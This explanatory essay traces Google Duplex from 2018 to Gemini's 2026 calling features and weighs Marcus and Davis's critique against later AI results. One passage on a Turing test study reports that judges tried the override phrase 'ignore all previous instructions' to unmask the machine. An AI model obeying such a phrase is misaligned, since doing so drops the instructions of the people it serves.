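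The 99% is the share of calls that were entirely automated, not the share that succeeded. A call is entirely automated even if the employee hangs up after the first sentence. The million bookings were successes, but Google did not give the number of attempts.

Duplex expanded to more kinds of calls over the following years. Android Authority's *What is Google Duplex and how do you use it?* (2024) describes it as active in most of the United States and some other countries, and able to make general appointments and ask restaurants about waiting times. In 2025 Google added a feature to Search that calls local businesses to ask about prices and stock.

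### From a model for each task to a written brief

While Duplex was taking on more kinds of errands, Google replaced the part that decides what to say. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), an original Duplex model trained on restaurant bookings needed many new examples before it could handle another type of business.

By 2022 Google was using LaMDA, a large language model built for conversation, on live calls. Other software still tracked how far the conversation had got, while LaMDA handled less predictable wording. This division gave Duplex some of the flexibility of a language model without leaving the whole booking to it.

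The current system can work from a written description of the job. Suppose a user wants a table at seven, would accept half past seven, needs room for a pushchair and would rather have no table than one outdoors. In 2018, Google would have needed training calls involving such conditions to cover them. Now the user states them in ordinary language before the call, and the model applies them when the restaurant makes an offer. If the host can only do half past seven, Duplex can accept because the description allows it, whereas Goode's caller kept repeating 7:30 in much the same situation.

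Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* that the whole calling system now runs on Google's Gemini 4 models, which handle understanding, planning and the conversation itself. GeekRadar adds that specialist audio and timing models work alongside Gemini. These help Duplex work out from the sound whether it is its turn to speak. This is difficult in a busy dining room, where a pause may mean that the host is looking in the diary, and a second voice may belong to a customer at the counter.

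Google still treats this as the same technology. *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*, published by Google Research on 20 November 2026, states that since 2018 Duplex has worked "behind the scenes across many Google products". Leviathan and Matias, who described the original design, wrote this account of the new one with Janet Zhou, a product manager for Google Maps.

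### Calling through Gemini in 2026

Google introduced two calling features in the autumn of 2026. The first, "Call for Me", began on 24 September as an early experiment for Pixel 11 owners. *Pixel 11 starts testing ‘Call for Me’* (Li, 2026) describes it as reminiscent of Duplex. According to Google's help page, as reported in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026), users must be adults in the United States with a paid Google AI subscription, and can make only a limited number of calls a day. Gemini shows the user the number and the information it plans to share, and dials only after the user approves.

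Gemini calls from the user's own number, introduces itself as an AI assistant, gives the user's name and says the call is being recorded. The user can listen, read a live transcript or take over the call. If the user taps "Take over", Gemini announces the change before it leaves the call, whereas in 2018 nobody told Goode that a human had come on the line.

Meta has been testing a similar service with its assistant, Muse, and the tests offer some evidence of the drawbacks of disclosing that a caller is an AI. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reports that businesses began hanging up when they realised they were talking to an AI. Meta then tried human contractors, but stopped because of privacy concerns and trouble with some call-centre operators. TechSpot gives no numbers, so the hang-ups may have been few. Still, Meta's service called businesses on a customer's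 behalf, so its calls were closer to Duplex's than the sales calls and games in the 2019 experiments.

The second feature puts Duplex itself inside Tasks in Gemini, a mode of the Gemini app that carries out errands. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*, reports that Tasks started in May as Gemini Spark, open only to paying subscribers, and that on 17 November Google made it free in six countries and added phone calls. The calls are available only in the United States. 何 (2026), in *Google整合Gemini與Duplex 推AI代打電話預約功能*, lists five excluded states: Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. All five were among the seven that Google left out in March 2019, so the same state laws may be the reason.

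Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who announced the feature in *Put Gemini to work for you*, gave an example from his own family. He asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book an early Friday service for a 2019 Honda. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini phoned both at once, waited on hold, booked a time and added it to his calendar, all in under five minutes. Duplex could not have booked a car service in 2018. However, Google chose which call to describe, as it did with the recordings that Pichai played, so the story is weak evidence of reliability.

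The remaining limits are on what Gemini may agree to. It cannot give a card number or pay over the phone, so a restaurant that wants a deposit has to wait for the user. If the employee asks for something outside the plan the user approved, Gemini ends the call and reports back. It opens each call by saying that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line, which is plainer than the November 2018 script. A business can opt out through its Google profile or, Faisal writes, by asking during the call.

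These rules make it harder to say what counts as a failure. If a call ends because the restaurant wants a deposit, the system has worked as Google designed it, but the user still has no table. Faisal notes that some tasks will still fail or leave the last step to the user. Google does not appear to have published a success rate for the new calls, and GeekRadar found no success rate for bookings at noisy restaurants in the November post. A useful figure would compare the share of requests that end in a booking the user wanted with the share a person gets when calling the same businesses, since some refuse small parties whoever calls. Outsiders could now collect much of this data themselves, because Gemini gives users a transcript of each call.

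## Marcus and Davis's argument and how it has fared

### The reasoning of the op-ed

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis taught at New York University when they wrote about Duplex. Marcus had studied how children learn language and had founded and sold an AI company. Davis worked on getting machines to reason with everyday knowledge.

Marcus and Davis's op-ed, which Gulf News reprinted as *Artificial intelligence not even close to humanlike thought*, calls the salon booking an impressive accomplishment, "assuming the demonstration is legitimate". They complain that Duplex's three tasks were so modest. Pichai had said that January that AI was more profound than electricity or fire, and researchers had once hoped that it would help revolutionise medicine or produce trustworthy robot helpers for the home. Their complaint would hold even if Google had staged the recordings.

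Marcus and Davis argue that Duplex's dependence on closed domains shows the limits of the whole field. Google had vast amounts of computing power and data, and perhaps more AI researchers than any other company. They reason that if even Google had to keep Duplex so narrow, then nobody knew how to do better, and Duplex was not a small first step towards anything more ambitious.

Marcus and Davis trace the difficulty to language. Just as a few symbols and rules produce infinitely many arithmetic equations, a modest set of words and rules produces infinitely many sentences, and a human-level AI would have to cope with all of them. A traveller can use a phrase book to ask when a shop closes without being fluent. Even a restaurant employee may say something no phrase book covers, such as "Unfortunately, we are redecorating the restaurant that week."

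Marcus and Davis think a good programmer could get around this by having the system ask, "I'm sorry, did you say you were closed that week?" They accept that such hedges may be enough in a short call, but expect them to become irritating or confusing in a long conversation about something complex. The workaround is harder than it looks, because the employee never said "closed". To ask the question, the system must already have inferred that a restaurant probably cannot serve dinner while the decorators are in, and that inference is most of the understanding the exchange requires.

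Some readers took the phrase-book comparison too literally. The trade magazine Electronic Design, for example, wrote that an American with a phrase book could make the salon booking in France or Germany. Marcus and Davis say that Duplex did not use phrase-book templates but learned its phrases from a huge set of recorded conversations. They argue that this ultimately makes no difference, because a company's data, however extensive, "will never match the creativity of human beings".

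Marcus and Davis propose returning to knowledge engineering, the older programme of writing human knowledge down as explicit rules. In the 1970s, for example, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred rules from specialists to identify blood infections and recommend antibiotics. For the restaurant, an engineer might write that a restaurant is closed during redecoration and that a closed restaurant takes no bookings. Exceptions make such rules difficult to write, since a restaurant might redecorate one room and serve dinner in the other. Marcus and Davis admit that the job "proved difficult and was never finished", but they want the field to resume it with help from cognitive psychologists, who study what makes human thinking so flexible.

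The design agency Big Medium, in a sympathetic summary, wrote that current systems tend to "mimic more than think". That is a fair paraphrase of one part of the op-ed, but it introduces a second standard. Marcus and Davis want a system to cope with new sentences, which anyone can check, and also to share "some of our core cognitive abilities", which depends on what goes on inside it. A system could meet the first standard without showing that it meets the second.

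### Can a system learn to handle sentences it has never seen?

Marcus and Davis describe Duplex accurately in their op-ed, and Google had published the same limits. Their inference from Duplex to the whole field is much weaker. A company may keep a product narrow because mistakes annoy the businesses it calls, even while its researchers work on something broader. In 2017 a group at Google had published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models (Duplex used an older, recurrent design). Less than a month after the op-ed appeared, OpenAI released GPT, its first language model of this kind. When Marcus and Davis wrote that the field did not "have a clue how to do any better", the transformer had been public for eleven months, although few people foresaw how capable models built on it would become.

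Marcus and Davis's argument about data is half right. Suppose a language had only 1,000 words, and only one in a billion ten-word strings was an acceptable sentence. There would be 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, strings, and 10²¹ of them would be sentences. A trillion words of text contain at most 10¹² ten-word stretches, so they could cover at most a billionth of those sentences. A system that recognised only the sentences in its training data would fail almost at once.

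But a learner can understand a sentence without having met it before, as Marcus and Davis's own comparison with arithmetic illustrates. There are infinitely many sums, yet a child who has practised a few hundred can add two numbers she has never seen together, because she has learned the method. Children also learn to talk after hearing a finite number of sentences. The argument therefore depends on a further premise, that neural networks do not generalise far enough from their data, and Marcus and Davis give no evidence for it in the op-ed.

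In a 2021 podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, Marcus described evidence from his earlier work. He distinguishes interpolation, handling new cases close to known ones, from extrapolation to cases far from them. In an experiment he published in 1999, infants listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with a simple pattern, such as "ga na na", where the last syllable repeats. They then heard new syllables and could tell whether the pattern had changed. The neural networks of the time could not do this. Marcus said in the interview that networks were still good only at interpolation.

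That was strong evidence about small networks. Whether the same limit applies to a large language model depends on what counts as close to its training data. In a collection of phone bookings, a sentence about redecorating may resemble nothing else. A model trained on a large part of the internet has processed many sentences about building work, closed shops and apologetic owners, and it can relate the new sentence to these by meaning even if none of them used the same words. More data can therefore turn what would have been extrapolation into interpolation.

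Marcus came close to conceding this in a 2022 interview for Undark's *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI*. He said that in a trillion words "almost anything you can think of is already talked about", to explain how GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could seem to understand language while only mimicking it. In the 2018 op-ed, he and Davis had objected that data could never cover what people might say. By 2022 he thought it covered nearly everything, and his objection was instead that the system did not understand it.

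The claim that Duplex was not a first step has held up better. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, defends a general version of it in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She calls it a fallacy to believe that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and repeats an old joke that this is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She also warns that a test called "reading comprehension" may measure something much more limited, because a system can score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions.

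Duplex's later history fits Mitchell's point, since Google got a more general caller by switching to a large language model rather than by adding one closed domain to another. But both systems relied on neural networks trained on large collections of human language. Marcus and Davis judged the product correctly, but they were wrong about the strategy behind it, which they wanted the field to reconsider.

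Mitchell agrees with Marcus and Davis that machines lacked common sense, and that psychology could help, which she thinks it could do by showing how young children acquire it. She gives less support to knowledge engineering. She lists the logic-based projects of the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Douglas Lenat, along with deep learning projects, among the many attempts to give machines common sense, and writes that no one yet knew how to do it. A reader can therefore accept everything Marcus and Davis say about Duplex and still doubt that hand-written rules would have done better.

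### Conversation, medicine and robots since 2018

Marcus and Davis wrote that open-ended conversation on a wide range of topics was "nowhere in sight". OpenAI released ChatGPT four and a half years later, and large language models now routinely hold such conversations. Nobody can test them on every possible sentence, but hundreds of millions of people try new ones on them. The models still make mistakes, as people do, but they cope with the great majority of what users type. The op-ed's pessimism was misplaced by its own standard, which was whether a system could cope with new sentences.

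A better-known kind of evidence is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online research service. In each game, the judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time on average.

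Over 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56% with the persona and 38% without. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works by hand-written rules, much like a phrase book. Judges took it for the human in 23% of its games.

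Without a persona, GPT-4o scored 21%, slightly below ELIZA. Yet GPT-4o can discuss almost any subject, while ELIZA matches keywords and turns the user's words into questions. The scores therefore measure how well each system passes for a person, not how well it handles language.

Marcus had complained to Undark that the Turing test is easily gamed. His example was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa and so had an excuse for dodging questions. GPT-4.5's persona may have helped it similarly, but it still had to respond fittingly to whatever the judge typed.

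Two details in Jones and Bergen slightly favour the op-ed. Unusual sentences were still the best way to identify a machine, as judges were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the other side would react, or tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions", though few did either. The games were also short, with a median of eight messages, and judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of them. Marcus and Davis had expected machines to have trouble in longer conversations about complex issues, which this experiment did not test.

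Marcus and Davis had named medicine as a worthier goal than booking haircuts, and AI research has since produced a substantial result there. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in Science of a system called MAI-DxO, which the company announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), older medical systems typically take in all the symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO starts with little information. A simulated panel of experts decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the answers come in.

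The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. It found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the difficult cases.

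These differences are large, and the task involves choosing questions as well as answering them. But the patients were simulated, the physicians worked alone instead of in specialist teams, and the study did not measure whether anyone's health improved. Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients at a Boston hospital.

MYCIN, a system built by knowledge engineering, is a precedent for caution. In a blind evaluation in 1979, specialists rated its recommendations above those of Stanford's own infectious-disease faculty, yet hospitals never adopted it for routine care. MAI-DxO is far broader, and its designers did not have to write medicine down as rules. It has not revolutionised medicine yet, but it can do much more than make "a restaurant reservation", which was as far as Marcus and Davis thought machine learning had got.

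Their other example, the trustworthy household robot, was slower to arrive, and their scepticism about it held for at least seven years. When the company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot Neo in October 2025, it planned to have employees guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned, much as Google's human operators took over difficult calls.

### Reliability and the return of symbols

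Marcus and Davis followed the op-ed with a book, *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019). Marcus has since made most of the argument on his own, basing it more on reliability than on the variety of language. He told the Carnegie Council that AI had been useful mostly where errors do little harm. A poor book recommendation wastes $25 at most, but a car that drives well in good light in Palo Alto may still hit a parked vehicle on a motorway.

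This argument still holds now that language models are fluent. A system that handles 99 sentences out of 100 refutes most of what the op-ed said about language, but whether anyone should rely on it depends on what happens when it gets the hundredth wrong. A failed restaurant booking means somebody loses a table, but the same error rate in a hospital could kill people.

In 2020 Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit" and published examples of its failures. Later models got many of those examples right. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote that Marcus's arguments gave academic credentials to people who believed AI was fake. Marcus replied, as quoted in Mind Matters' *Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering “phony comfort”* (2024), that Newton had confused improving on a specific example with eliminating a general class of errors. He wrote that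 the published examples were presumably in the training data by then, and that causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning remained unreliable.

The distinction is sound, since a model can learn the answer to a published puzzle without getting better at similar ones. But it also makes the claim hard to refute, because a critic can attribute a correct answer to the model having seen it before and take a wrong answer as evidence that the class of error persists. A fairer test would define the class in advance, use fresh examples and compare the model's error rate with that of people.

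Marcus has partly done this by betting with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would succeed at ten specified tasks. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he knew of no success on any of them as of 3 September 2026, though he has a stake in the outcome.

In the same post Marcus went further, calling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra's approach to a recent test "*extraordinarily* vindicating". Astra had just scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, and 99% with a special set-up. The test's organisers reported that it kept compact symbolic notes on each environment, such as the current level and what each control did. Marcus had campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that combine neural networks with symbols. He added that the key question was how robust the ability is.

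Astra's notes support Marcus's view that explicit symbols help a system to reason. They give weaker support to the op-ed's proposal that researchers formalise human knowledge so that programs could apply it. Astra apparently wrote the notes itself, about environments that were new to it, so no engineer had supplied the rules. If a network can learn to make its own symbols, there is less reason to write them by hand. Marcus also points out that outsiders know little about how Astra works, and OpenAI may have built in more structure than it has described.

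Mathematics gives Marcus a better example. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed how much it owed to Alpöge's guidance, to Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and to mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people had written in Lean over several years.

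Mathlib is very nearly what the op-ed meant by knowledge engineering. People wrote down what they knew as formal statements, and a machine applied them. But Claude, a neural network, supplied much of the reasoning, while the rules guaranteed that the result was correct, and both were needed. Mathematics also suits such rules unusually well because theorems have no exceptions, unlike everyday rules such as "a restaurant closes while it redecorates".

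Similarly, Marcus expects little of this success to carry over to medicine, biology or business, where nobody can check an answer formally, and says he predicted this in 2024. He was less definite about an earlier set of results from OpenAI. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote in October that the system behind them might be a real step towards general intelligence or merely a clever use of Lean, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell.

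Microsoft's diagnosis study is some evidence against such a sharp limit, since MAI-DxO did well in medicine without a proof checker, though only on simulated patients. Another of his criticisms was out of date within days. He had called the Riemann proof "hardly elegant" because of its length, but Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that by 26 November Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

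A 2026 experiment comes closer to testing the symbolic approach by itself. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a program with no neural network on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. The leading language models score far higher but cost far more. In a contest on a different set of puzzles, the program and a neural system together scored 31.53%, more than either could alone. Case and Danger say they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Marcus was also arguing for combining the two approaches by 2022, but the op-ed had not mentioned doing so.
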